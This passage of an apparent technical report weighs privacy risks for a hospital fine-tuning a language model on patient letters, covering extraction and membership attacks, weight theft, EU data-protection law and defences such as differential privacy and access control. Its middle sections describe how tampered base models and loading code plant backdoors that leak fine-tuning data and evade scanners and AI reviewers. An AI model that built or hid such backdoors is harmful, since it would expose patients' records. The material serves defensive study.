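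A second round of training also does not reliably erase records learned in the first. Wang and Asokan took the LLaDA model they had tuned on Enron emails and trained it further on general instructions. Prompts then recovered fewer email addresses, but three of the four prompt types recovered phone numbers about as easily as before, or slightly more easily.

Researchers dispute how much stored text further training can bring out. The 2026 paper *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* fine-tuned GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1 on an author's books, then asked them to expand plot summaries of a book held back from the fine-tuning. It reported that the models reproduced up to 85–90% of some books. Cooper argues that this number is invalid. The measure counts any run of five matching words, pooled over 100 attempts per excerpt, and the summaries already contain many of the words. When the researchers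 fine-tuned GPT-4o on synthetic stories instead, it scored 19.4% on *The Handmaid's Tale*, which they described as near-zero extraction. They also ran no control on books published after the models' training.

Some of the extraction was real, because the longest unbroken match was about 460 words, too long to be chance. But Cooper estimates that generating the text for GPT-4o alone cost about $11,500. A hospital auditing its own model could easily make the same mistake of counting short overlaps as memorisation. If it prompted the model with a summary of a case, the output would share short phrases with the real letter even if the model had never seen that letter.

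### A base model built to leak

The hospital downloads its base model from a public site, and whoever prepared the file could have altered it so that fine-tuning stores records in a convenient form. Feng and Tramèr (2024), in *Privacy Backdoors*, showed how to do this with a "data trap", a unit inside the network that computes

h = max(0, w·x + b)

from an input x, with weights w and a bias b that the attacker has set so that very few inputs make h positive. When one does, a training step changes w by −ηg·x and b by −ηg, where η is the learning rate and g is the rate at which the loss changes with h. Dividing the first change by the second gives x. If the input is (0.2, 0.7), η is 0.1 and g is 5, the weights change by −0.1 and −0.35 and the bias by −0.5, and the division returns 0.2 and 0.7. The attacker knows the original values, so a copy of the finished weights is enough to work this out.

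Later training steps would otherwise overwrite the captured input. Feng and Tramèr therefore made g large and positive, so that the step that captures an input also pushes the unit below zero for every later input. This preserves the captured input until training ends. They recovered near-perfect copies of whole questions from BERT, a small, older language model that they had fine-tuned to classify questions.

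Their attack assumes full fine-tuning. Training an adapter leaves the original tables unchanged, so a trap in those tables would capture nothing, but an attacker could try to tamper with the adapter too. *MineGrad* (2026) does this and recovers fine-tuning data from gradients, the corrections computed during training. Hospitals exchange gradients when they train a shared model, but not when they train alone.

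Other tampering lets attackers learn about training data through the API. Feng and Tramèr built a version in which a unit activates only on one chosen input, so the attacker can tell with certainty from the model's output whether that input was in the training set. Wen and colleagues (2024) altered models so that an attacker can more easily tell whether chosen records were used in fine-tuning. According to *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026), their method shifts the model's loss on those records before fine-tuning and adds a second training objective to preserve the model's normal performance.

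These membership attacks need a target record, but Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Be Careful When Fine-tuning On Open-Source LLMs*, recovered records they had never seen. Before releasing a model, they trained it to respond to a secret instruction by repeating a user query from its training data that began with a given word. After a customer fine-tuned the model on new data, the same instruction made it repeat the customer's queries. They recovered up to 76.3% of 5,000 queries word for word in realistic conditions, and up to 94.9% when they knew the opening words in advance. In one comparison on a 7-billion-parameter model, this tampering raised recovery from 9.1% to 39.6%. The attack also worked with adapters.

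A customer could test for this by asking the model for its training data in various ways. Zhang and colleagues defeated that test by using a nonsense phrase as the secret instruction. The model then output 35.9% of the queries when prompted with the phrase and 6.2% when asked in plain English, close to the 4.6% from an untampered model.

The attack depends on training the model to predict the queries as well as the answers, which some popular software does by default. A customer can turn that off, but this would not help the hospital much if the letters are the answers. Access is a bigger obstacle for the attacker, because the hospital's web page is internal and the base model's maker would also need a login or an accomplice who has one.

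Some models come with program files as well as weights, and the customer's software runs those files to load the model. *Secret Stealing Attacks on Local LLM Fine-Tuning through Supply-Chain Model Code Backdoors* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack hidden in these files. During fine-tuning, the code finds strings shaped like phone numbers or passwords, gives each a serial number, and repeatedly trains the model to return the string when asked for that number. It also adds a check code so that the attacker can recognise false answers, and it keeps the extra training out of the reported loss. With adapters on a 3-billion-parameter Llama, the attack recovered over 98% of planted secrets in three tasks, including medical questions and answers, while task performance fell by less than 3%.

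Four code scanners raised no alerts, and neither Gemini 3 Pro (20 reviews) nor GPT-5.6 Sol (10 reviews) identified the theft. The attack has a capacity limit. When secrets made up 0.68% of the training text instead of 0.37%, recovery fell to 67% on the 3-billion-parameter model and 85% on an 8-billion-parameter model. Clinic letters, with a name, address and hospital number at the top of each, could easily exceed that density.

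The best defence is to avoid running code from the model's publisher. Li and colleagues found that nearly half of the 60 top text-generation models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, require users to run such code, so the hospital would have to choose one of the others. To detect altered weights, Wen and colleagues suggest checksums, short codes computed from a file that reveal any change to it. A checksum can reveal that a third party has uploaded a doctored copy, but it doesn't protect the hospital if the original publisher is the attacker.

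### What copied weights add

Someone who copies the hospital's weights can carry out every attack that works through the web page, without a login, query limit or log. They can also read exact probabilities and choose the decoding settings, which affect how much they can recover. With LLaDA, for example, Wang and Asokan recovered more addresses by giving the model more steps to fill in the blanks. The hospital can close a leaking API, but it can't retrieve copied weights, and the thief can keep them until better attacks are developed.

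Exact probabilities help most when the model has only weakly memorised a record. Suppose fine-tuning raised the probability that the model completes a particular prompt with a patient's six-digit number from one in a million to one in ten thousand. Someone using the web page would need about 10,000 attempts to see the number once, among thousands of wrong ones. Someone who has stolen the weights can compute the probability of all million candidates and start with the highest. The weights help much less with strongly memorised numbers, because the web page may give the correct number on the first attempt.

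Researchers disagree about whether access to the weights helps with membership inference. *White-box vs Black-box* (2019) derived the best possible test under certain assumptions about how training distributes the weights, and found that it depends only on the loss, so an attacker who can see the loss would gain nothing from the weights. *A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference* (2026) relies on this result. Suri, Zhang and Evans (2024), in *Do Parameters Reveal More than Loss for Membership Inference?*, showed that the result fails for stochastic gradient descent, the standard family of training methods, and that the best test does need the weights. Their attack uses the curvature of the loss around the finished weights, which takes a great deal of computation for a model with 70 billion weights. In practice, the weights may add little. *The Surprising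 Effectiveness of Membership Inference with Simple N-Gram Coverage* (2025) used only the text a model produces and matched or beat leading attacks that had full access.

None of this reads letters directly out of the file. Researchers have reconstructed training images from the weights of small networks by adjusting an image until it fits, but text consists of separate tokens, which nobody can adjust by small amounts. Morris, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Approximating Language Model Training Data from Weights*, therefore searched public text for substitutes. They subtracted the base model's weights from the fine-tuned ones, which gives the overall direction in which training moved the model. For each candidate text x they computed u(x), the change that a training step on x would make, and chose a set of texts whose changes add up to that direction:

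choose the set B that maximises Σ u(x) · (θ_tuned − θ_base), summed over x in B

Morris and colleagues tested the chosen passages by training a new model on them. For a model that sorts news stories by topic, 1,000 chosen Wikipedia passages gave 80% accuracy, compared with 65–66% for random passages and 88% for the real data. So a thief could copy much of what the model does without its training set. But the chosen texts were not the originals, and in the tests on general web text they were hardly more similar to the originals than random texts were. The method began to pick out the real training data only when the researchers mixed it into the candidates. A thief with a separate pile of stolen letters might therefore learn which of them the hospital had used, but would not get new ones.

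Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, came closest to directly comparing a weight-holder with an API user. They ran a base model and its fine-tuned version on the same web text, which was unrelated to the fine-tuning data, and calculated the difference between their activations at the first few tokens. Activations are the lists of numbers that pass between a model's layers. They translated the average difference into words. They also added it to the model's activations while it wrote, which pushed its answers towards the style and subject of the fine-tuning data. An AI agent used these clues to guess what each of 33 models had learned.

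With the clues and five questions to the models, the agent identified the general subject in 91% of cases. An agent that could only chat with the models did so in 39% of cases, even with 50 questions. The first agent identified specific details in 30% of cases, and the chat-only agent in 1%.

That is a large gap, but it concerns subjects and facts that many training texts shared, so it is little evidence of whether one patient's letter could be recovered. Minder and colleagues' models had also trained on very narrow material, such as documents repeating a few false facts about baking. The traces were weaker after more realistic training on a specialist field, and when the researchers mixed in an equal amount of unrelated text, the agent on average did no better than a poor guess. The subject of the hospital's training data is not secret anyway, unless the hospital has tuned a model on letters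 from, say, a single HIV clinic.

On this evidence, the hospital should guard its weights at least as closely as the web page, mainly because a thief has unlimited time and leaves no log. The evidence does not show that a thief would recover many times more letters than a determined member of staff with a login. The web page could well be the larger risk for strongly memorised details, because it has many more users.

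### Whether the weights are personal data

For a hospital in the European Union, the possibility of extraction also affects whether the model file legally counts as anonymous. In Opinion 28/2024, the EDPB (2024), the board of European data-protection authorities, rejected the view that models trained on personal data are always anonymous. A model counts as anonymous only if the likelihood of extracting the personal data of people in the training set directly from the model is insignificant, and so is the likelihood of obtaining such data through queries, whether on purpose or by accident. Both tests take account of all the means that anyone is reasonably likely to use.

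An assessment of whether a model is anonymous should also consider unintended disclosure of the model, according to the law firm CMS in *EDPB Opinion 28/2024*. A filter on the web page would therefore not be enough, because it doesn't protect a leaked copy. The responsible organisation must demonstrate anonymity with evidence, according to IAPP's *EDPB weighs in on key questions on personal data in AI models*. A hospital that fine-tuned a model on unredacted letters would find that hard, given the recovery rates for email addresses and phone numbers.

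Hamburg's data protection commissioner takes the opposite view, which Simmons & Simmons describe in *Do LLMs actually store data?*. In this view, a model holds only fragments of words and the statistical relations between them, and personal data arises only when someone enters a prompt and the model answers. This fairly describes how models store text, but it doesn't explain why the form of storage should matter legally. If a model returns a patient's number whenever it is prompted with the right few words, the number is recoverable from the model file, however the file encodes it.

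German courts have taken the same position as the EDPB in copyright cases. In November 2025 a Munich court ruled for GEMA, the German music rights society, against OpenAI. It held that song lyrics encoded as probability weights can still be copies if simple prompts reproduce them, according to Osborne Clarke's *Artificial intelligence*. That judgment is under appeal, but the same court largely upheld GEMA's claims against the music generator Suno on 31 July 2026, according to Simmons & Simmons' *GEMA v Suno AI* (2026). Suno argued that its weights hold only learned patterns. The court found it enough that a work is fixed in the parameters and can be made perceptible by technical means, according to Morrison Foerster's *Munich Regional Court Finds Unlicensed AI Music Training Infringing*.

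The English case Getty Images v Stability AI came out differently, largely because of the evidence. Taylor Wessing's *Regional Court of Munich I* (2025) recounts that the court accepted that models can memorise but found no proof that this one had memorised any of Getty's works. None of these cases concerned personal data, so they don't bind a data-protection authority, but the judges asked the same factual question of whether anyone can recover the original from the model.

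Whether a file counts as personal data may also depend on who holds it. In EDPS v SRB, a dispute between two EU bodies, the EU's Court of Justice considered data in which codes replace names. According to Mondaq's *It's nothing personal*, the judgment suggests that such data can be personal for one party but not for another that has no means of identifying anyone. By analogy, encrypted weights might be personal data for the hospital but not for a cloud company without the key, though the court did not decide that.

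If the weights are personal data, the engineer who copies the adapter to a laptop has caused a data breach, even if nobody prompts the model. A patient who asks the hospital to erase their records could also ask it to remove them from the model, which may require retraining.

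## Training so that less can be recovered

A patient's letter is easiest to protect before training. The hospital can leave some letters out, strip identifiers from the rest, and cut repeated text. It can also stop training early and add noise during training. Of these measures, only adding noise provides a mathematical limit on what an attacker can learn.

### Leaving letters and fields out

A model can't memorise a letter that was never in its training set. Ronaghi, Tonekaboni and colleagues (2026), in *Clinically Grounded Privacy Evaluation of Medical LMs*, measured how much leaving a letter out protects a patient. They trained a 9-billion-parameter model on 378,035 notes from American family practices, then prompted it with a patient's name, date of birth, visit date, doctor and practice, which an appointment reminder might show. In 95.9% of attempts, the model reproduced at least 30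 consecutive tokens from that patient's notes.

Another test measured whether the output gave away a diagnosis. Among patients whose notes were in the training set, mentions of HIV in the output distinguished those who had HIV from those who did not with an AUC of 0.82. For similar patients whose notes were not in the training set, the AUC was 0.50, which is no better than chance. For abortion, the AUC was 0.91 for patients in the training set and about 0.62 for the others.

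The hospital could therefore start by leaving out the clinics whose letters would do the most harm if recovered. Sensitive details could still remain, because a cardiology letter may list a patient's HIV drugs. The model will also probably write worse letters for the excluded clinics.

Leaving out the name, address and hospital number at the top of each letter does less harm to the model's usefulness, because the model learns nothing about medicine from them and the records system can add them after the model has drafted the text. Ronaghi and colleagues' prompt worked on notes that opened with such details, so removing them would probably make that prompt less effective, though the researchers did not test this.

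### Removing identifiers

Names, dates and phone numbers also occur in the body of a letter, where software has to find them, and that software varies a lot in quality. *A local language model layered with rule-based and neural detectors* (2026) cites a test on nursing notes in which dictionary-based tools found 97% of the names and a model trained on other hospitals' notes found 39%. If an archive the size of Erlangen's has five names in the body of each letter, the dictionary-based tools would leave about 2,200 names in the training set at that rate, and the model would leave about 44,000. The hospital needs to measure the rate on its own letters, but even that result may be too high, because human-checked answer keys can also miss identifiers, as *Institution-Specific LLM Prompting Recovers PHI* (2026) reports.

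Removing every identifier from patient notes would still leave clues to who the patients are. In *Paradox of De-identification*, Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026) used a standard tool to remove the identifiers from 222,949 notes from a New York hospital. They then trained a small language model to guess six facts about each patient, including sex, borough and type of insurance, from the remaining text. The model guessed sex correctly more than 99.7% of the time. The researchers looked up the guesses in a database of all the patients and picked a match at random. At best, this found the right person in 0.34% of cases, compared with 0.0091% for an attacker who always guesses the most common values.

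That attacker had the full notes and a complete patient list. Someone attacking the hospital's model would first have to extract a long passage, so the risk should be lower. But a patient with a rare disease and an unusual job is easier to recognise than the average suggests. *Towards the Anonymization of the Language Modeling* (2025) also found that indirect identifiers were more likely to leak than direct ones, because there are more distinct indirect identifiers to protect.

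Removing identifiers can also damage the letters. A tool that mistakes a disease's name for a surname deletes a diagnosis, and a language model asked to rewrite a letter without identifiers may change its medical content. *Not What the Doctor Ordered* (2025) examines this loss of clinical information.

### Removing repeated text

Noor, Lyu and Jiang (2026), in *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models*, give the clearest evidence that repeating data in fine-tuning makes it easier to recover. They planted the same 50 email addresses and phone numbers in the training data of a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model, varying only the number of copies. When prompted with the text before each one, the model reproduced none of them after one copy, 36% after five, 90% after ten and 98% after fifty.

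Other models needed more or fewer copies. With different sets of planted details, Llama-3.2-1B returned 64.4% of them at ten copies, while Gemma-3-1B returned almost none at ten and 61.7% at fifty. At one copy, Llama returned very little, although Al Sahili and colleagues had recovered a third of the phone numbers from the same model under similar conditions. This difference strengthens the suspicion that the age of the Enron emails, or a higher learning rate, inflated their single-copy figure.

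Deduplication software removes repeated passages before training. According to *Merlin* (2026), Lee and colleagues cut verbatim memorisation in pre-training about tenfold in a 2022 study by removing exact repeats. Exact matching misses near-copies, such as a paragraph in which a doctor has updated one date, and these contribute to memorisation about 0.8 times as much as exact copies. *Byte-Exact Deduplication in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) reports that near-copies are also common. In its test on 13,197 real chatbot prompts, exact matching flagged 5.8% as duplicates and near-matching flagged 31.3%.

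The hospital should look mainly for repeated text within each patient's file. Ronaghi and colleagues found that 45% of the passages their model had memorised occurred in several patients' notes, and many of these were templates that reveal little. Among the passages that were both revealing and specific to one patient, 37.5% occurred in more than one of that patient's notes, probably because doctors copy text from earlier notes into new ones.

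Deduplication can't do much about a phone number that appears in thirty otherwise different letters, and it may also matter less for names. Szep, Marin Ruiz and colleagues (2026), in *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models*, trained models on 26,306 discharge letters from a Munich hospital and found that how often a name appeared in the letters explained less than 24% of the variation in how often the model output it. Names in the letters' headers were among the most frequent, but the model memorised them only when the learning rate was about ten times higher. The drawbacks of deduplication are small by comparison, though removing a letter's copied history gives the model a less complete example to learn from.

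### Stopping early

Engineers usually stop training when the model does best on text it has not seen. *Early Detection and Reduction of Memorisation for Domain Adaptation and Instruction Tuning* (Slack and Al Moubayed, 2025) showed that this is often too late to avoid memorisation. The study fine-tuned eight models, including Pythia, Mistral and Llama models with 1.4 to 70 billion parameters, on eleven public datasets that ranged from film reviews to biomedical abstracts, using at most 5,000 samples and eight epochs per run. After every epoch, the researchers gave the model 12 to 20 tokens of each training sample and checked whether it produced the next 20 tokens exactly. Memorisation rose sharply in the first few epochs, often well before performance peaked.

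They used partial copying as an early warning of word-for-word memorization. They measured the share of four-, five- and six-token sequences in the real continuation that also appeared in the model's output, in any order. Samples that the model would reproduce word for word after the next epoch already scored higher than the rest. Their rule was to stop training once the average score over the training set passed 20%.

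They also tried adding a penalty to the loss whenever the model became much more confident about a short sequence than the original model had been. For comparison they tested an existing method, Goldfish loss, which leaves randomly chosen tokens out of the loss so that the model never learns a passage in full. These are the results for Llama 3 70B, averaged over three types of task:

| Method | Samples memorised | Task performance lost |
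|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 25.7% | – |
| Early stopping | 11.6% | 7.9% |
| Penalty on confident sequences | 7.4% | 5.0% |
| Goldfish loss | 8.3% | 5.2% |

The paper's headline reduction of up to 40% is relative to early stopping. Compared with ordinary training, the penalty cut memorisation on this model by 71% and early stopping cut it by 55%. The 7.9% performance loss from early stopping could matter to a doctor who has to correct the drafts, although Slack and Al Moubayed describe it as minimal.

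The penalty needs the original model's probabilities at every step, which normally means keeping a second 70-billion-parameter model in memory. A hospital that trains an adapter can instead get them by switching the adapter off, though this takes extra computing time. Even without the penalty, the adapter would memorise less than the models in these experiments, which had their full weights changed.

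Neither method protects any particular patient. A rate of 7.4% on 5,000 samples still means 370 memorised passages, and medical phrases were among the types most at risk. The stopping rule also relies on an average, which barely changes if the model memorises one hospital number.

### How differentially private training works

Differential privacy limits how much any single record can change the trained model. Let M be the training procedure, which involves some randomness, and let D and D′ be two training sets that differ in one record. M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every set S of possible trained models,

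P[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · P[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

Training with a given letter can make any outcome at most e^ε times as likely as training without it, apart from a small failure probability δ, typically 0.00001. A smaller ε means stronger protection.

The standard way to achieve this is DP-SGD, a version of stochastic gradient descent. Each training step goes as follows:

1. Pick a random batch of letters and compute the gradient gᵢ, the correction to the weights, separately for each letter.
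2. Clip each gradient to a maximum length (norm) C, by replacing gᵢ with gᵢ · min(1, C/‖gᵢ‖).
3. Add up the clipped gradients.
4. Add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σC to every coordinate of the sum.
5. Divide by the number of letters in the batch and use the result to update the weights.

Suppose C is 1, a routine letter has a gradient of length 0.5, and a letter with an unusual history has one of length 8. In ordinary training, the unusual letter has 16 times as much influence on that step. Clipping shrinks its gradient to 1 and leaves the routine letter's at 0.5, so the ratio falls to 2. The noise then hides the remaining influence, because no letter can change the sum by more than C and the noise is σ times C. Privacy accounting software calculates ε from σ, δ, the number of steps and the share of the letters in each batch.

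Small archives end up with more noise in each update for the same level of privacy. Step 5 divides by the batch size, which shrinks the noise, so a batch of 4,096 letters leaves far less of it in each update than a batch of 64. But 4,096 letters would be more than a quarter of an archive like Erlangen's, and using that much of the data in each training step requires a larger σ for the same ε.

The guarantee also holds whatever anyone later does with the model, a property that *Differentially Private Subspace Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes as post-processing invariance. It therefore applies equally to an employee who uses the model through a web page and to someone who has stolen the weights. It does not protect the training file itself.

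### What ε promises

Suppose an attacker thinks it 50% likely that a particular letter was in the training set. Ignoring δ, access to the model can multiply the odds by at most e^ε, so the attacker's confidence can reach at most e^ε / (1 + e^ε). This limit is 73% at ε = 1 but 99.97% at ε = 8, where the guarantee offers almost no protection against membership inference.

Extraction is different because the attacker starts with a much lower chance of success. *Memorization Is Not Extraction* (Che, Xu and Yuan, 2026) shows that the chance of recovering a secret is at most δ + e^ε · κ, where κ is the chance of guessing it without the model. For a random six-digit hospital number, κ is one in a million.

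| ε | Highest certainty that a letter was used, starting from 50% | Highest chance of naming a six-digit number in one guess |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 52.5% | 0.0001% |
| 1 | 73.1% | 0.0003% |
| 5 | 99.3% | 0.015% |
| 8 | 99.97% | 0.3% |
| 14 | 99.9999% | No useful limit |

The last column also ignores δ, which would add 0.001 percentage points. An ε of 8 therefore protects a patient's hospital number reasonably well, but only weakly protects the fact that they were a patient. A diagnosis that one patient in ten has is also weakly protected, because its κ is 0.1, and multiplying that by e^8, about 2,981, gives a limit far above 100%.

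### Protection per letter and per patient

These limits apply to a single record, which in most experiments is one text. A patient with k letters in the training set gets a guarantee of only about kε. Patients in Ronaghi and colleagues' study had an average of 14 notes each, so training at ε = 1 per note would give an average patient ε = 14, the bottom row of the table. Che and colleagues show that the exact worst case for memorisation is slightly better than kε implies, but the difference is negligible at 14 copies.

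The remedy is to define a record as everything about one patient. *Learning Differentially Private Recurrent Language Models* (2017) described converting a guarantee for one text into a guarantee for one person as impractical, and protected each person directly instead. *Mind the Privacy Unit! User-Level Differential Privacy for Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2024) compares two ways to protect each person when fine-tuning language models. The hospital could apply the conversion but limit how many letters each patient contributes, which keeps k small. Or it could sample a few of a patient's letters at each step, combine their gradients and clip the result to C, so that the limit applies to the patient directly.

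Either way, the hospital has to know which patient each letter belongs to, and because there are fewer patients than letters, each patient is hidden among fewer others. A patient who also appears in a relative's letter, for instance in a family history of cancer, still gets less protection than the stated ε.

### What private training costs in accuracy

Noor and colleagues compared ordinary training, clipping without noise, and DP-SGD at ε = 5. They ran each method three times, training rank-16 adapters for three epochs on data that contained 800 email addresses and phone numbers, each appearing 1 to 50 times. The table shows how many of the 2,400 attempts recovered the address or number. It also shows accuracy on sorting news by topic and on judging whether one sentence follows from another, where guessing scores about 33%.

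| Model | Recovered: ordinary | Recovered: clipping only | Recovered: ε = 5 | News topics: ordinary, ε = 5 | Sentence pairs: ordinary, ε = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 831 | 364 | 0 | 90%, 78% | 79%, 47% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 1,096 | 691 | 0 | 90%, 83% | 87%, 74% |
| Gemma-3-1B | 175 | 218 | 0 | 90%, 75% | 75%, 58% |
| VaultGemma-1B | 129 | 109 | 0 | 89%, 48% | 54%, 32% |

Clipping alone barely reduced accuracy and more than halved the leakage from Llama, but it increased the leakage from Gemma-3. Google pre-trained VaultGemma with differential privacy, and *VaultGemma* (2025) reports no detectable memorisation of the model's pre-training data. The model still leaked details of the data used in ordinary fine-tuning, so a hospital can't protect its fine-tuning data by choosing such a base model.

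The accuracy losses are severe, but tuning the training settings for DP-SGD would probably reduce them. Noor and colleagues used a batch size of 64 and the same learning rate throughout to keep the comparison fair, whereas DP-SGD needs very large batches to give useful results, according to *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026). That paper's title also suggests that differentially private training makes models less factually accurate, which matters in medicine.

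Szep and colleagues used settings suited to private training and got more encouraging results on real hospital text. They trained Llama-3.2-1B to write follow-up plans from the Munich discharge letters. At ε = 6, its score for similarity to the doctors' plans fell only from 0.715 to 0.699. On a much smaller set of 2,553 pathology reports, where the task was to extract facts, the score fell from 0.86 to 0.55. The tasks differ, but the results fit the expectation that private training lowers scores more on small datasets.

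They also tested Llama-3.1-8B on the discharge letters, by supplying the text before a patient's name and counting the names that came out.

| Llama-3.1-8B | Before fine-tuning | Ordinary fine-tuning | ε = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct name | 13 | 8 | 13 |
| Correct name, given its first letter | 83 | 48 | 50 |
| Any name from the letters | 1,781 | 5,469 | 1,177 |
| Task score | 0.40 | 0.74 | 0.72 |

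The first column suggests that differential privacy may protect larger models better than Szep and colleagues think. They conclude that it protects them less well than smaller ones. But the untouched model had presumably never seen these private letters, so its 13 correct names were probably lucky guesses at common German ones, and no privately trained model produced more than 13. A fairer control would be a model trained on other letters from the same hospital, which would also have learned the local style.

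None of these studies tested private training on a 70-billion-parameter model. *Efficient Differentially Private Fine-Tuning of LLMs via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) tested models of up to 7 billion parameters, with ε between 0.5 and 8. Adjusting the noise during training improved on fixed settings in every case. The hospital would have to measure the drawbacks of private training at its own scale.

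Some researchers doubt that differential privacy is worth its drawbacks. *Revisiting Privacy, Utility, and Efficiency Trade-offs when Fine-Tuning Large Language Models* (2025) rates ordinary adapters above differential privacy on privacy, utility and efficiency. But Noor and colleagues' ordinary models were also adapters, and they recovered 94.7% of the details that appeared 20 times in Llama-3.2-1B's training data.

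### Is ε = 8 worth having?

Critics object that practitioners choose values of ε that guarantee very little. Marek, Rossi and colleagues (2026) support this with measurements on the 1-billion-parameter Pythia model in *Benchmarking Empirical Privacy Protection for Adaptations of Large Language Models*. They used a strong membership test with a shadow model trained on similar data. For adapters trained on text that resembled the model's pre-training data, the test's average AUC was 1.00 with ordinary training, 0.71 at ε = 8 and 0.52 at ε = 0.1. They recommend ε below 0.1.

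An attacker who had only the public base model for comparison did much worse, with an AUC of 0.52 at ε = 8. Some of the benchmark's other figures are hard to attribute to leakage. Full fine-tuning at ε = 0.1 averaged an AUC of 0.75 on the same kind of text, although a correct guarantee at that level would allow no more than about 0.55. Differences between the member and non-member texts or a flaw in the implementation could explain this.

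The best reply to the critics is that extraction fails at the same values of ε. Noor and colleagues recovered nothing in 9,600 attempts at ε = 5, or in further tests at 3 and 8. For a phone number with 50 copies in the training data, the formal limit at ε = 5 grows to 50 × 5 = 250, which is meaningless, yet no such number was recovered. The formal worst case can therefore be much worse than what happens in practice. But the tests used simple prompts on small models, and 240 failures per model at 50 copies can't exclude a true extraction rate of around 1%.

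The worst case also becomes realistic if someone has tampered with the base model. Feng and Tramèr showed that their backdoors let an attacker learn nearly as much as the guarantee permits, so a loose guarantee is unsafe on a model from an untrusted source. With a trustworthy base model, an ε between 3 and 8 seems to protect phone numbers and hospital numbers reasonably well, but it is poor protection for the fact that someone attended an HIV clinic. Leaving the clinic's letters out of the training data is safer.

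### Why filters and unlearning are weaker

An output filter blocks answers that contain, for example, a known patient's name or a long passage matching a letter in the training data. It offers no protection if someone copies the weights, and a user of the web page may get around it by asking for a phone number with a space between the digits. Che and colleagues cite earlier work that found such filters hide memorisation without removing it.

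Unlearning trains a model further so that it forgets chosen records. In Szep and colleagues' repeated runs on the 1-billion-parameter Llama, one unlearning method cut the number of correct names recovered with a first-letter hint from about 46 to 29, but the number of recovered names that appeared anywhere in the letters did not fall. Training the model to prefer answers with the names masked worked much better on the 8-billion-parameter model, where it cut the number of correct names from 48 to 3 and lowered the task score from 0.74 to 0.70.

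However, those tests used only prompts, and a model can learn not to output a name that is still stored in its weights. Che and colleagues point to studies in which supposedly forgotten text came back after light fine-tuning on loosely related public data. Anyone with a copy of the weights could do this. Retraining from the public base model without the patient's letters removes them from the new model, but it requires another full training run and doesn't affect copies of the old weights that have already left the hospital.

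## Restricting who may query the model and what it returns

A hospital's records system checks permission for each document, so it can show a receptionist an appointment letter and withhold a psychiatric report about the same patient. A model fine-tuned on those documents can't apply permissions this way, because every document adjusts the same weights and no subset of the weights belongs to one patient or ward. The login page can only control who may query the model, so anything in the training set could be exposed to anyone it admits.

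### An audience no wider than the data allows

Bhatt, Rajore and colleagues (2025), in *Enterprise AI Must Enforce Participant-Aware Access Control*, a position paper from Microsoft, draw a strict rule from this. A person may use a fine-tuned model only if they have permission to read every document it was fine-tuned on. If R(d) is the set of people who may read document d, then

audience of the model ⊆ R(d₁) ∩ R(d₂) ∩ … ∩ R(dₙ)

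Under this rule, everyone who can query the model is already allowed to see all of its training data, so it doesn't matter how much the model memorised or how clever the attack is. The rule also covers paraphrases, which output filters do not. Bhatt and colleagues point out that a filter can't tell whether an answer came from a document the reader isn't allowed to see.

Suppose the hospital's training set has 14,000 letters that 2,000 staff may read, and the hospital adds 300 from a psychiatric ward that only 40 of those staff may read. The psychiatric letters make up about 2% of the training set, but they reduce the number of staff who may query the model from 2,000 to 40.

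Bhatt and colleagues treat choosing the documents and audience as a graph problem. The graph has documents on one side and people on the other, with a line wherever a person may read a document. A permitted model corresponds to a biclique, a group of documents and people in which every person has a line to every document. Finding the biclique with the most lines is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. For each distinct access list, their shortcut collects every document open to everyone on the list, then adds anyone else who may read all of those documents. It keeps the largest result. Microsoft uses a version of this in Copilot Tuning, which trains models on a company's own documents.

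For the hospital, leaving out the psychiatric letters gives 28 million lines (14,000 × 2,000) and including them gives 572,000 (14,300 × 40), so the shortcut would leave them out. The psychiatric ward would then get a model trained on no psychiatric letters. This is one reason to give some people or documents extra weight, which Bhatt and colleagues suggest for future work.

If doctors may open only the letters of patients in their care, nobody may read the whole training set, so the rule permits no model at all. The hospital could instead apply the rule between wards, and rely on removing identifiers and on differential privacy within each ward. Bhatt and colleagues reject differential privacy for company data, partly because a business secret often appears in many documents and the guarantee weakens for large groups of records. This objection is weaker for patient letters, because a hospital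 can treat all of one patient's letters as a single record.

### One adapter per permission group

The hospital could train a separate adapter for each permission group, instead of leaving restricted letters out, and load only the adapters that the user is allowed to use. *AdapterSwap* (Fleshman, Khan and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a hospital where a cardiologist and a finance officer both ask what an average cardiac visit costs. The cardiologist's answer draws on an adapter trained on patient records, and the finance officer's on one trained on payroll and supplies. The software ranks the adapters by how closely their training data resembles the question, and excludes any that the user has no right to.

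They tested the design on pages from 21 websites, treating each site as a permission group. They gave four 7-billion-parameter models the first half of a page and measured perplexity on the second half. Perplexity is e raised to the average loss, so lower is better. A perplexity of 2.4 means the model typically gave the correct token a probability of 42%, and 15.2 means about 7%.

| Base model | Right adapter allowed | Right adapter blocked | Two top-ranked adapters combined |
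|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon | 4.2 | 16.1 | 14.4 |
| Gemma | 3.1 | 68.0 | 588 |
| Llama 2 | 2.4 | 15.2 | 19.5 |
| Mistral | 1.9 | 28.2 | 34.8 |

Blocking the right adapter made the pages much harder to predict, as intended. In the last column, the right adapter was one of the two combined in 82–88% of cases, but combining it with another lost nearly all of its benefit. A psychiatrist who may read both general and psychiatric letters needs a combination like this.

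*Permissioned LLMs* (Jayaraman, Marathe and colleagues, 2025) compares three ways to serve people who belong to several groups: running all of a user's adapters and averaging their effects, merging the adapters into one beforehand, or training a new adapter on the pooled data of each combination of groups. The researchers measured how far word-for-word accuracy fell when they swapped the right adapter for one from other groups. For Llama 3.1 8B on short factual questions, with users who belonged to two groups, accuracy fell by 20 percentage points with averaging, 18 with merging and 59 with pooled training. The drops for averaging and merging were smaller mostly because those methods had already lost knowledge.

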